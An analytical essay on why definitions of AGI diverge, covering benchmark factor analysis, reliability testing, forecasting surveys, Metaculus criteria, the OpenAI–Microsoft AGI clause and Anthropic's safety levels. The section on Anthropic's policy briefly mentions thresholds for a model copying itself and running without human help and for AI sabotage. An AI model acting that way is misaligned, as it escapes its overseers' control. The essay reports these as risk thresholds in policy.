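"Human-level AI" suggests a machine that reaches the human level at most things at about the same time. OpenAI's stages rest on a related assumption, that abilities arrive in a set order. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tested whether AI models have general intelligence in the sense that psychologists use, which is that those who do well at one thing also do well at others, regardless of how many things they can do.

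Krakauer used principal component analysis, which is closely related to factor analysis. Suppose a school has every pupil's marks in five subjects. If the same pupils do best in all five, a single number for each pupil can predict nearly all the marks, but it predicts little if different pupils do best in each subject. Factor analysis looks for a few hidden numbers of this kind, and principal component analysis finds the one that accounts for the most variation in marks. In Krakauer's analysis, the AI models were the pupils and the benchmarks were the subjects. In tests of people, one such factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation.

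Krakauer collected published scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. More than half of the possible scores were missing, so the main analysis uses the 19 models that had results on all five core benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science.

One factor accounted for 90% of the variation among these models, but much of that is an effect of time. Later models beat earlier ones at everything, just as ten-year-olds beat five-year-olds at both reading and running, though these are separate abilities. Krakauer corrected for this by subtracting each benchmark's trend over time and, separately, by comparing only models from the same period.

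| Models compared | Number of models | Variation that one factor accounts for |
|---|---|---|
| All with complete scores | 19 | 90% |
| The same models, with the trend over time removed | 19 | 77% |
| Released March 2023 to March 2024 | 7 | 92% |
| Released April to September 2024 | 7 | 77% |

The "fall" in the paper's title is the drop from 92% to 77%. Krakauer thinks it happened because companies began to specialise, having previously all trained bigger models on more data. The evidence for a real drop is thin, since each figure is based on seven models. When Krakauer shuffled the scores at random to remove any connection between benchmarks, one factor still accounted for about 58% or more in one shuffle out of twenty. A further comparison on four benchmarks found 64% for models released from September 2024 onwards, but it included only four models. Krakauer acknowledges that the data can't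 confirm a second factor.

Saturation may also have caused part of the drop. The average score rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods. As scores bunch near the top, the differences between models shrink and depend partly on luck. This weakens the connection between benchmarks even if no company has specialised.

Krakauer also reports that, once the general factor is removed, models that do better than expected on one benchmark tend to do worse on others, and treats this as a trade-off between skills. Much of this pattern is a mathematical result of removing the factor. The five benchmarks count almost equally towards the general factor, so what remains of each model's five scores must add up to roughly zero, and a high remainder on one benchmark means lower remainders on the others. This alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25, close to the −0.24 Krakauer found. Only the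 strongest individual correlations, such as −0.80 between school arithmetic and graduate-level science, might indicate a real trade-off.

Even 77% is more than psychologists usually find in people, so abilities did mostly rise together on these five benchmarks. Other tests give better evidence of unevenness. On Hendrycks and colleagues' test, GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories. Different companies' models also lead in different fields. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored a record 170 on Epoch AI's index for mathematics, but 164 for software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

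In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) explains how an AI can improve overall and still be uneven. Gans compares an AI's knowledge to a bridge on pylons, with alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres. The planks sag on the long spans, which make up 80% of the walk across. Doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres. Every part of the bridge is then safer, but the longer spans still make up 80% of the walk. The model is theoretical, and this result depends on adding pylons evenly. If a company put the new ones in the longest gaps first, its AI would become less uneven.

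Because machines' abilities are uneven, people who treat one ability as a sign of the rest will announce AGI too early, while those who require every ability may not announce it until long after machines are far better than people at most things.

### People change what counts as passing

A definition that requires only that AI "can do" a task doesn't specify how often the AI has to succeed. This hardly mattered when models failed at most things and a single success was notable, but it matters more when people give AI work that they don't plan to check.

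GPT-5 Pro's early results on Tier 4 illustrate the choice. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, the model solved six of the 48 problems in each of two runs and eight altogether, so it must have solved four problems both times. Its score was 17% if one success in two tries was enough, 13% on a single try, and 8% if it had to succeed twice.

In February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote in the International AI Safety Report that leading systems still struggled with seemingly simple tasks such as counting the objects in a picture. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured how reliably models do such tasks. Their exam has 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four, and those within a group differ only in details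 such as names or layout. Each of 18 models answered every question six times. From the results, Kelly and colleagues estimated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it answered each question in a group four times.

The five best models got 96–98% on a single try but averaged 85.8% when all 16 answers had to be right. The scores of some lower-ranked models fell much more.

| Model | One try | At least 1 of 16 right | All 16 right |
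|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 100% | 83.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 100% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |

If errors fell at random, a model that was right 96.8% of the time would get 16 in a row only about 59% of the time. GPT-6 Astra did so 83.4% of the time because its errors cluster on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, which is a lack of ability rather than consistency.

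We cannot conclude from the 85.8% that these models are below the human level, because there is no comparable human figure. Kelly and colleagues had four people answer one question from each group, but did not ask them to answer 16 times. The people got 90.8% right, less than the best models on a single try. The choice of questions also favours people. Every question was one that at least one model had got wrong during the exam's design, and Kelly and colleagues kept only the groups whose first question at least three of the four people had solved. Before they removed the other groups and the faulty questions, people got 80.3% right.

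The kinds of error are more informative than the totals. Mistakes in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Models sometimes gave the textbook answer to a famous riddle even though the examiners had changed its key detail, which suggests that a correct answer to the original might have come from memory.

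### Vague wording stops being harmless

In June 2026, Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, compared the search for AGI to a drive to the Bay Area, the region around San Francisco. Someone driving from New York, for example, can head for "the Bay Area" for days, because the 50 miles or so between San Francisco and San Jose hardly matter on a trip of nearly 3,000 miles. Near the end, the driver has to know which city to head for.

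When Goertzel and Legg settled on the name AGI in the early 2000s, it made little practical difference whether the term meant matching a typical adult or the best expert in every field, because no machine was close to either. By 2026 a system could be near the first standard and far from the second, so calling it "human-level" was no longer precise enough to act on.

*Disagreement on AGI suggests it's near* makes an earlier version of the comparison, using a holiday in New York. Travellers agree on the general direction while they are far away, and argue about which Broadway theatre to go to only when they get close. The author infers that AGI must be very near because people now argue about whether it has arrived.

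This inference is weaker than the comparison itself. People also argued about whether the models of 2023 were AGI, and some who said no then still say no about much better models. A dispute can also last because people have different destinations in mind. If two travellers are heading for New York, and one means the city while the other means Niagara Falls, in New York State, they will disagree in Times Square about whether they have arrived, and the second will still have hundreds of miles to go.

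The definitions of AGI also don't form a single scale, so an improvement may bring a model closer to one without bringing it closer to another. Astra, for example, has come close to what Chollet means by intelligence, at least in games, but remains well short of the standard in OpenAI's charter.

### Is a revision learning or moving the goalposts?

The goalposts for AGI have moved in both directions. People who deny that the latest model is AGI are often accused of making the term harder to satisfy, a complaint Forrester made about Astra's critics. Other changes have made it easier. Science News reports that AGI at first included physical tasks such as making coffee or fixing a car. When robotics fell behind, most of the field narrowed the term to tasks at a computer, and more recently to most of the "economically valuable" ones.

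The philosopher Rudolf Carnap described a legitimate way to change a concept, called explication, in which someone replaces a vague concept with a more exact one for a particular purpose. In everyday speech, "fish" once included whales because they live in the sea. Zoologists adopted a narrower concept that excluded whales, because they could make many more generalizations that held for all the animals it covered. Carnap wanted the new concept to be similar to the old one, exact, useful for stating general laws, and as simple as those three requirements allowed.

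*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* argues that "AGI" is defective in this sense because people rely on the term to decide cases that it can't. Carnap's approach allows more than one replacement. A researcher who studies learning may do best with Chollet's efficiency-based definition, and an economist with a list of paid tasks. But someone who shows that a system meets one of these exact definitions could mislead people by announcing it as "AGI", which most listeners understand in the old, broad sense.

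W. B. Gallie, another philosopher, gave a reason to doubt that any replacement will satisfy everyone. In 1956 he argued that some concepts, such as art and democracy, are essentially contested. People who understand these concepts keep disagreeing about how to apply them, partly because the words express approval as well as describe. Calling a country a democracy is usually praise, so people with different political values apply the word to different countries.

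"Intelligence" is also a word of praise. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, in *Unsocial Intelligence*, find that definitions of AGI rest on incompatible values, and *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* offers no definition because the term is so contested. It is less clear that AGI meets Gallie's condition that the rival parties recognise a shared original example. The human mind is the obvious candidate, but Goertzel considers the human level arbitrary and Bach expects true intelligence to be more compact than a person.

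If AGI is even partly like democracy, better evidence about machines won't end the argument over what counts as AGI. But people who disagree about whether Astra is AGI can still agree on facts about its performance, such as how many moves it needed to finish a game.

Readers can catch many bad revisions to a definition by checking whether someone stated and justified the change before the result it affects. The timing matters because a person who already knows the result can choose, perhaps without noticing, the definition that gives the answer they want.

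ARC Prize passes this test because it said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove a system was AGI, and it kept that position after Astra scored 99.9%. Greg Brockman's description of AGI as a "spiritual concept" fails the test if he meant it to replace the definition in OpenAI's charter, because he offered it at the launch of the model in question and gave no justification.

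Some honest revisions fail as well. In 1996, when Deep Blue first won a game against the world champion, Hofstadter said he had once believed chess required thought and now realised it didn't. He changed his mind after the result, but he had learned from it how far a fast search could go. He also admitted he had been wrong, which people who move goalposts rarely do.

Corrections of plain errors are another exception. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists two faulty problems that it found in January 2026, after many models had taken the test. One had a mistake in the grading and the other in the question itself. Epoch AI regraded the first and reran the second on every model that had scored above 10%. The late date is no reason for suspicion, because the problems were faulty regardless of which models gained from the corrections.

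The test can also miss a biased revision. A company could loosen its definition a year before releasing a model it already expects to meet the looser one. It therefore also helps to ask who wrote the definition, who profits from it, who checks whether a system meets it, and who may change it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* includes these questions in its audit of each definition.

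### Why keep the old definitions?

Even a justified revision makes it harder to compare the present with the past. Krakauer could use only 19 of 39 models because the early models predated the newest benchmarks, and companies had stopped routinely reporting the older benchmarks for the later models. If developers had kept running the older tests, it would be much clearer whether abilities have diverged. An old test can be useful even after models score near its maximum, because a sudden low score would show that a new or cheaper model had lost an ability.

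Old definitions also let others hold people to what they said. Hofstadter's prediction about chess was valuable because it was specific enough to be proved wrong. If he had reworded it after 1997 to mean some harder game, nobody could have learned from the mistake. Similarly, outsiders can compare Astra's results on professional tasks with the standard OpenAI chose for its charter eight years earlier.

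*The easiest way to achieve artificial general intelligence* points out that when researchers redefine a familiar term, many people never hear of the change. If researchers defined sentience so that a robot could qualify by recognising itself in a mirror, many people would take the news to mean that the robot was sentient in the ordinary sense. A new name for the new concept would prevent some of this confusion. Failing that, a version number, like those on ARC Prize's benchmarks, at least shows readers that the test has changed.

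## How much do forecasts of AGI depend on the definition?

Two people can agree about how fast AI is improving and still predict AGI for different years. Suppose both believe that AI can do 50% of office tasks today and will gain 10 percentage points a year. If one sets the threshold for AGI at 60% and the other at 90%, the first will expect AGI in one year and the second in four.

The faster AI improves, the less the forecast depends on the threshold. At 5 points a year, AI would reach 60% in two years and 90% in eight, so the gap between the two forecasts would grow from three years to six. At 40 points a year, it would reach 60% in three months and 90% in a year, a gap of nine months.

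Forecasters often expect the last tasks to take longest. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 how much paid human work AI could do. The median answers were 21.5% of tasks already, 40% in five years and 60% in ten. Respondents gave even odds that AI could do 90% of tasks in 25 years and 99% in 50, so they expected the last nine percentage points to take as long as the 68.5 before them. Defining AGI as 90% of tasks would give a forecast of 2043, and raising the threshold to 99% would move it to 2068. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the exact dates deserve little weight.

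### Every task, or every occupation?

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found a much larger gap in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at one of six leading AI conferences and journals. Of these, 1,714 predicted when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", which the survey called high-level machine intelligence. In response to a separate question, 774 predicted when labour would be fully automated, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply.

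Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The averaged forecast reached a 50% probability in 2047 for every task but not until 2116 for every occupation. Their earlier surveys found similar gaps. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance* (2017) describes the first survey, which had 352 respondents.

| Year of survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
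|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The gap is strange because the two achievements are nearly the same. A surgeon's job consists of tasks such as diagnosing, operating and talking to patients. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, they could presumably do the surgeon's job too. Slow adoption by hospitals can't explain the difference, because both questions included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption".

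Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the 69-year gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations. Respondents may have thought of the two as less closely connected than they are. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, but this difference could explain the gap only if respondents thought a very long disruption was likely.

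The order of the questions is a more plausible cause. Before the question about all occupations, respondents predicted automation dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers. They also had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured a diplomat or a nursery teacher will probably give a later date than someone thinking about "tasks" in general. Researchers could check this by leaving out the earlier questions for half of the respondents.

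Forecasts can differ even when they use the same definition. Half of the respondents received fixed probabilities and named the year when each would be reached, while the other half received fixed years and gave a probability for each. The first group gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance within 17 years, and the second within 34. A 17-year difference between two published forecasts might therefore come from the form of the question, even if the definitions match.

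### Two forecasts of 2047

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports answers from April and May 2026, the median expert expected AGI in 2050. The median superforecaster expected it in 2047, the same year mentioned earlier for a different achievement. Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of prediction, mostly about geopolitics. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most of the superforecasters on the institute's panel earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a US government forecasting tournament.

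| | Survey of October 2023 | Panel of spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Every task, physical ones included | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation |
| People in the comparison | Human workers | The 90th percentile of professionals, as they performed in 2025 |
| Cost | Lower than that of human workers | Up to five times that of human workers |
| Availability | Feasible | On sale |
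| What settles it | Not specified | More than half of the panel agrees |
| Condition | No major disruption to science | The panel agrees before 2100 |

The panel's definition is easier to meet because it leaves out robots and allows the AI to cost more than a person, but harder because a company must have put the system on sale. The matching dates therefore don't confirm each other, and the difference between 2047 and the experts' 2050 doesn't mean that experts became more pessimistic.

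Fixing the human baseline at 2025 is an improvement on most definitions, because it keeps the standard from rising as professionals use better AI.

The 2050 date in the last row is the one by which experts saw a 50% chance of the panel agreeing that AGI exists, assuming that it agrees before 2100. The median expert gave that assumption an 80% chance of being true, so someone who gave exactly the median answers would put the overall chance of agreement by 2050 at 40%, not 50%. The corresponding date for a 75% chance was 2065, so this person would reach an overall chance of 50% in about 2057 if the probability rises evenly between the two dates.

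Panelists were also forecasting a vote, so one who expects AGI in 2040 but thinks most colleagues will take five years to accept it should answer 2045. Such questions are easy to misreport. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, a reader thanks the institute for revising its report after a mistake about an earlier question of this kind.

A footnote to the 2026 results describes AGI as a commercial system that outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Beating the best accountant in the world is much harder than beating nine accountants out of ten, so quoting the footnote with the date of 2050 misstates the panel's forecast.

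### How much of the disagreement is about words?

In April 2026, researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, reviewed the field of AGI forecasting. Their report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), lists eight families of definition. Three compare AI with people at work, with standards ranging from the typical worker to the best experts. A fourth is the psychometric definition of Hendrycks and colleagues. The other four respectively require a system to pursue its own goals, automate AI research, automate science in general, and change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

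Sarma and colleagues also separate three stages: a capability exists somewhere, people use it widely, and it measurably changes the economy or society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. American factories took two to four decades to become more productive after they began to adopt electricity. But ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, so past delays may not predict how long AI will take. The 2023 survey was about the first stage, while the 2026 panel required a commercial product, which is closer to the second.

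Sarma and colleagues mix up definitions in their review. In one passage, they attach the survey's date of 2047 to machines that can do "most human professions" as well as a typical person, which is an older and much easier standard. They also write that full automation of labour requires economic deployment, although the survey told respondents to ignore adoption. Language models wrote most of the review's first draft, and the researchers list merging distinct concepts among the errors they had to correct.

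Their main conclusion, that definitions explain only part of the disagreement, still seems right. They point out that people with similar training, working in the same organisation with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. This is clearest on specific questions. In 2025, the institute's experts estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, by 2040. A quarter of them gave at least 81%, while another quarter gave no more than 30%. The question doesn't mention "AGI", so the definition of that term can't explain the difference. AI has since helped to prove one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, so the more confident group was closer to the outcome.

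The 2026 panel also forecast when an AI model would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. All three groups used the same threshold, so most of the nine-year gap between the superforecasters and the public presumably reflects different expectations about the technology.

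Definitions probably also explain part of why the earliest forecasts are so early. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows AI down much. By this they mean roughly that a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the best human researchers without AI. That is one occupation, whereas the panel's definition covers every mainly non-physical one, so some of the gap between 2027 and 2050 comes from the difference in definitions.

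But a system of this kind would speed up its own improvement, and the other occupations might follow soon after. Few people who expected such a system in 2027 would expect the rest to take until 2050. Lifland and colleagues also used newer evidence, since they wrote in November, six months after the panel answered. They cite METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate.

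Sarma and colleagues found several weaknesses in the methods behind all these dates:

- No one has a track record of predicting AGI, because no forecast of it has come true or failed under agreed criteria.
- Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, which cuts short the trends that forecasters extend.
- Some influential models predict when computers will match the processing power of a human brain. They assume that this would produce AGI, and modest changes to the estimates can move the date by decades.
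- Outsiders have not systematically tested these models.

They also cite evidence that forecasters tend to put AGI about 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they are asked. Recent surveys fit this pattern. The forecast was 24 years in 2023, and in 2026 it was 24 years among experts and 21 among superforecasters. But it was 45 years in 2016 and 38 in 2022, so the pattern doesn't always hold. A definition that becomes stricter as AI improves could produce the same effect, because the predicted date would keep getting later even if every forecaster were right about the technology.

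### How Metaculus settles the question

Forecasting platforms try to avoid this by fixing in advance what will settle a question. On Metaculus, the person who writes a question also writes its resolution criteria, users enter probabilities, and administrators apply the criteria. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Metaculus, 2020) opened in January with four tests. *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020) set four harder ones in August.

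In February 2026, Ethan Mollick counted three of the four "weakly general" tests as passed, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). The first four rows of the table use his count.

| Question | What the system must do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general | Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Prize's silver medal | Passed by GPT-4.5, on Mollick's count |
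| Weakly general | Solve Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to | Passed by GPT-3, on Mollick's count |
| Weakly general | Reach the 75th percentile of students in SAT mathematics, from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data | Passed by GPT-4, on Mollick's count |
| Weakly general | Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play | Outstanding in February 2026 |
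| General | Pass a long Turing test with judges who try hard to expose it | No agreed pass |
| General | Assemble a detailed model Ferrari, or do something equivalent | No agreed pass |
| General | Average 90% on MMLU, a test of academic subjects, with at least 75% in each | Several models above 86% by 2024, so probably passed since |
| General | Solve 90% of the programming problems in the APPS benchmark at the first attempt | Probably within reach of current models |

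Metaculus had not accepted either achievement by June 2026. Mollick's count is open to several objections, including that it credits three different models when the question is about one system. A newer model could probably pass all three tests, but somebody would have to demonstrate it.

The SAT criterion limits a system to ten SAT exams in its training data. In 2020 this was a sensible way to stop a program from memorising the exam, but it suits language models badly. A model that has read much of the internet has probably seen more than ten exams, so it could answer every question correctly and still fail the criterion. Most companies don't publish their training data, so a model could also pass without anyone being able to confirm it.

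The Loebner Prize, a yearly contest for chatbots, last took place in 2019, and no program ever won its silver medal. Metaculus resolved a separate question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI*, as "Ambiguous". The question about weakly general AI can still be resolved, because it requires only a test of the same type, but administrators now have to decide what the contest's judges would have accepted.

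Solving Winograd schemas means less than their designers intended. In the schema "The jug would not fit in the box because it was too large", the word "it" refers to the jug, but if "large" becomes "small", it refers to the box. The designers wanted puzzles that a program couldn't solve with statistics from large collections of text. OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* reports that statistical methods did far better than anyone had expected. A chess computer had exposed the same weakness in an earlier test of intelligence.

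People also misjudged which test AI would pass last. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) called the Turing test the hardest of the four, because it is the only one in which people actively try to make the machine fail. By Mollick's count, GPT-4.5 passed it while the test involving a 1984 video game remained unmet. An AI company has little commercial reason to spend money on that game, so meeting the criterion may depend on whether anyone tries.

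### When the fixed question drifts

Forecasts on Metaculus suggest that its question about weakly general AI has become a poor guide to general ability. The median forecast date was February 2027 when 1,645 people had made forecasts, August 2027 by October 2025, and 23 June 2028 by June 2026. That date was 22 months away in October 2025 and about 24 months away eight months later.

AI improved quickly over those months. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) tracks individual forecasters, and everyone in it who changed their AGI date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. The median for Barnett's harder question also moved slightly earlier, from October 2033 to February 2033. The forecast for the easier question probably moved later because users had become less sure that anyone would complete and document its tests, not because they thought AI had become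 less capable.

Sarma and colleagues argue that forecasting platforms produce earlier dates than surveys because a specific target is narrower than AGI in the broad sense, and so easier to hit. This is plausible for Barnett's question, since a system could pass all four tests and still be unable to run an office. But narrow criteria can also make the forecast date later. A system that did every office job well would not meet Barnett's criteria until it had also assembled a model Ferrari using a robot.

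Each additional test makes this delay more likely. If four tests each have an 80% chance of a documented pass by 2029, and the results are independent, the chance that all four will be passed and documented by then is only 41%. In practice, a model that passes one test is more likely to pass the others, so the true chance would be higher, but it can't exceed the chance for the least likely test.

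Fixed criteria still have a large advantage over a forecast without them, such as an OpenAI executive's 2026 prediction that AGI would come "by the end of the year". The executive can call almost any outcome a success. On Metaculus, nobody can drop the Atari game from the criteria after a disappointing launch, and people can look back to see which tests they misjudged. Administrators must interpret phrases such as "of the type that would win", but they have much less leeway than someone who never wrote down a test.

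The 2026 panel reduces the drift by leaving the verdict to experts, who can ignore a test that is no longer useful. But the experts can also change their minds about what AGI means before they vote. The fixed tests are better for scoring forecasters, while the panel's definition, with its fixed 2025 baseline, is more useful to someone who wants to know when AI will be able to do most office work.

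Some betting markets instead let the company decide whether it has achieved AGI. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI* lists a market that pays out if OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI. In April 2026, its prices implied a 15% chance of an announcement before 2027 and a 44% chance of one before 2030. Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027* shows a similar market that accepts an announcement by "an official representative of the company".

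That criterion is hard to apply to Greg Brockman's "Welcome to the AGI era", which stopped short of a formal declaration. A trader could have predicted GPT-6 Astra's abilities perfectly and still not known whether those words would count. The price mostly reflects what traders think OpenAI will choose to announce, and it may not reflect even that accurately. Struct's page shows only $9,139 of liquidity, and Sarma and colleagues warn that a wealthy participant can move the price in such thin markets.

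## What happens when a contract, law or safety rule depends on the definition?

A vague definition of AGI makes a forecast hard to score. In a contract or criminal law, the definition can determine which company may sell a technology or whether an engineer goes to prison. OpenAI and Microsoft tied a commercial licence to AGI, Anthropic tied its safety precautions to a scale of levels, and two members of Congress want to tie prison sentences to superintelligence. The companies have since removed or rewritten their thresholds.

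### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) traces the clause that would have ended Microsoft's rights once OpenAI reached AGI. He relies mostly on OpenAI's own announcements, but the $100 billion test comes from a press report.

| Date | Term | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
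| July 2019 | Microsoft may commercialise some "pre-AGI technologies" | OpenAI's announcement |
| 2023 | AGI means systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits | A report by The Information in December 2024, citing documents OpenAI gave to investors |
| October 2025 | An expert panel must verify any declaration of AGI | OpenAI's announcement |
| February 2026 | The definition and the process stay the same | A joint statement by the two companies |
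| April 2026 | Payments and licence run to fixed dates | OpenAI's announcement |

Originally, OpenAI's board could reportedly declare AGI by a vote, but the charter defined AGI too loosely to give the board an exact test. The board also wasn't neutral, because a declaration would have freed OpenAI from Microsoft's claims. The clause fits OpenAI's stated mission that AGI should benefit all of humanity, but it also gave the company something to bargain with. We can only guess which mattered more to the people who negotiated it.

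The $100 billion test is hard to apply because the reported wording requires only "the ability to generate" the profits and sets no deadline. Suppose a model made $5 billion in profit a year. One expert could say it already had the ability, because it would reach $100 billion in twenty years if customers kept paying. Another could reply that no model stays competitive for that long.

The sum was the most that OpenAI's earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to receive, so its purpose was probably to protect Microsoft's investment until the technology could generate enough money to repay it in full. That purpose has little to do with how intelligent the technology is.

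The October 2025 agreement took the final decision away from OpenAI. It also limited the harm from a wrong or late decision, because Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end in 2030 even if the panel never verified AGI. But the panel could act only after OpenAI declared AGI, so OpenAI still controlled the timing. The panel would also have needed a definition. In February 2026 the companies said that "the contractual definition of AGI" remained the same, without saying what it was, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it still included the $100 billion.

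In April, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison infers from the quoted phrase that the AGI clause no longer applies. In September, Greg Brockman said that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, which supports Willison's inference.

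The new terms depend on fixed dates, so applying them doesn't require deciding whether AGI has been built. If the October 2025 terms had still been in force when Brockman said "Welcome to the AGI era", lawyers would have had to work out whether that counted as a declaration. But the fixed dates also removed the clause's original protection. If OpenAI builds something in 2029 that everyone agrees is AGI, Microsoft will still have a licence to it.

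### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

Anthropic published a voluntary safety policy in September 2023 that sorted AI models and the precautions they needed into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It based them on biosafety levels, which match a laboratory's precautions to the germs it handles. A laboratory that studies Ebola, for example, needs sealed suits and filtered air that a laboratory growing harmless bacteria does not. Under the policy, a more dangerous model would need stronger protection against theft and misuse.

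Biosafety officers have an easier job because they deal with known pathogens such as Ebola, whose danger changes little from year to year. Anthropic had to plan for models that nobody had built, so it described the lower levels and left ASL-4 and above for later. It promised to define the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below. This was a sensible way to avoid fixing definitions too early, and it gave the company a deadline for writing them.

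Anthropic dropped the promise in March 2025 because, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dangerous abilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". A model might be able to help someone make a biological weapon before it could automate AI research, or the other way round, so a single number can't describe both cases.

Anthropic had already loosened the connection between models and levels in October 2024, when it limited the term "ASL" to safeguards, which it would choose according to particular abilities. Before then, the term could also refer to a model. The company also stopped specifying its tests in advance, explaining that its most accurate tests changed often and that predefined ones could miss new risks or trigger warnings too early. Instead, its staff had to make a case that a model was still well short of a dangerous threshold.

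Anthropic's 2023 policy set a threshold for a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. Reaching it would have automatically triggered stricter safeguards. In 2024 Anthropic turned the threshold into a "checkpoint" that led only to more testing, because it no longer thought abilities at that level justified ASL-3 protection. According to the changelog, the company had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats.

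Anthropic's 14 May 2025 change to its ASL-3 security standard, which is meant to stop thieves from stealing a model, is harder to judge. The standard had excluded only the most sophisticated insiders working for a state. The change also excluded other sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee acting alone. Eight days later, Anthropic activated ASL-3 protections for the first time, with Claude Opus 4. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger of weapons misuse came from large numbers of users getting round its safeguards. Those may be good reasons, but people may well be suspicious when a company narrows a standard a week before having to meet it.

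The February 2026 version dropped fixed levels for future models. Anthropic had found lists of required controls for future abilities "overly rigid", though it still uses ASLs to describe the protections on existing models. The policy now names four dangerous situations. Two involve chemical and biological weapons, the third is AI with the opportunity for serious sabotage, and the fourth is AI that automates research in fields such as energy, weapons or AI itself. For each, the policy describes the argument a developer should be able to make. For example, if a model could help an amateur make a known weapon, its developer should argue convincingly that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

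An argument about risk can include protections that nobody had invented when Anthropic wrote the policy. But a company can get away with a weak argument more easily than with skipping a lock that a checklist requires, because anyone can see the lock is missing, while judging the argument takes an expert with access to the evidence. Anthropic acknowledges that companies may disagree about what counts as a good assessment.

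The same version separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic argues that if careful companies paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It kept some narrower promises. For instance, if it has or will soon have a highly capable model and clearly leads its competitors, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

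In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research institute GovAI thinks on balance that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. That is true of a promise that has already failed. But a safety promise is most useful when keeping it is expensive, and regulators and competitors can't rely on it if the company can withdraw it at that point.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. They also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company. Outside experts must review a risk report if it covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information. These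 reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic and may publish their criticisms, but the policy gives them no veto. The July version lists nine versions in under three years, five of them from 2026.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

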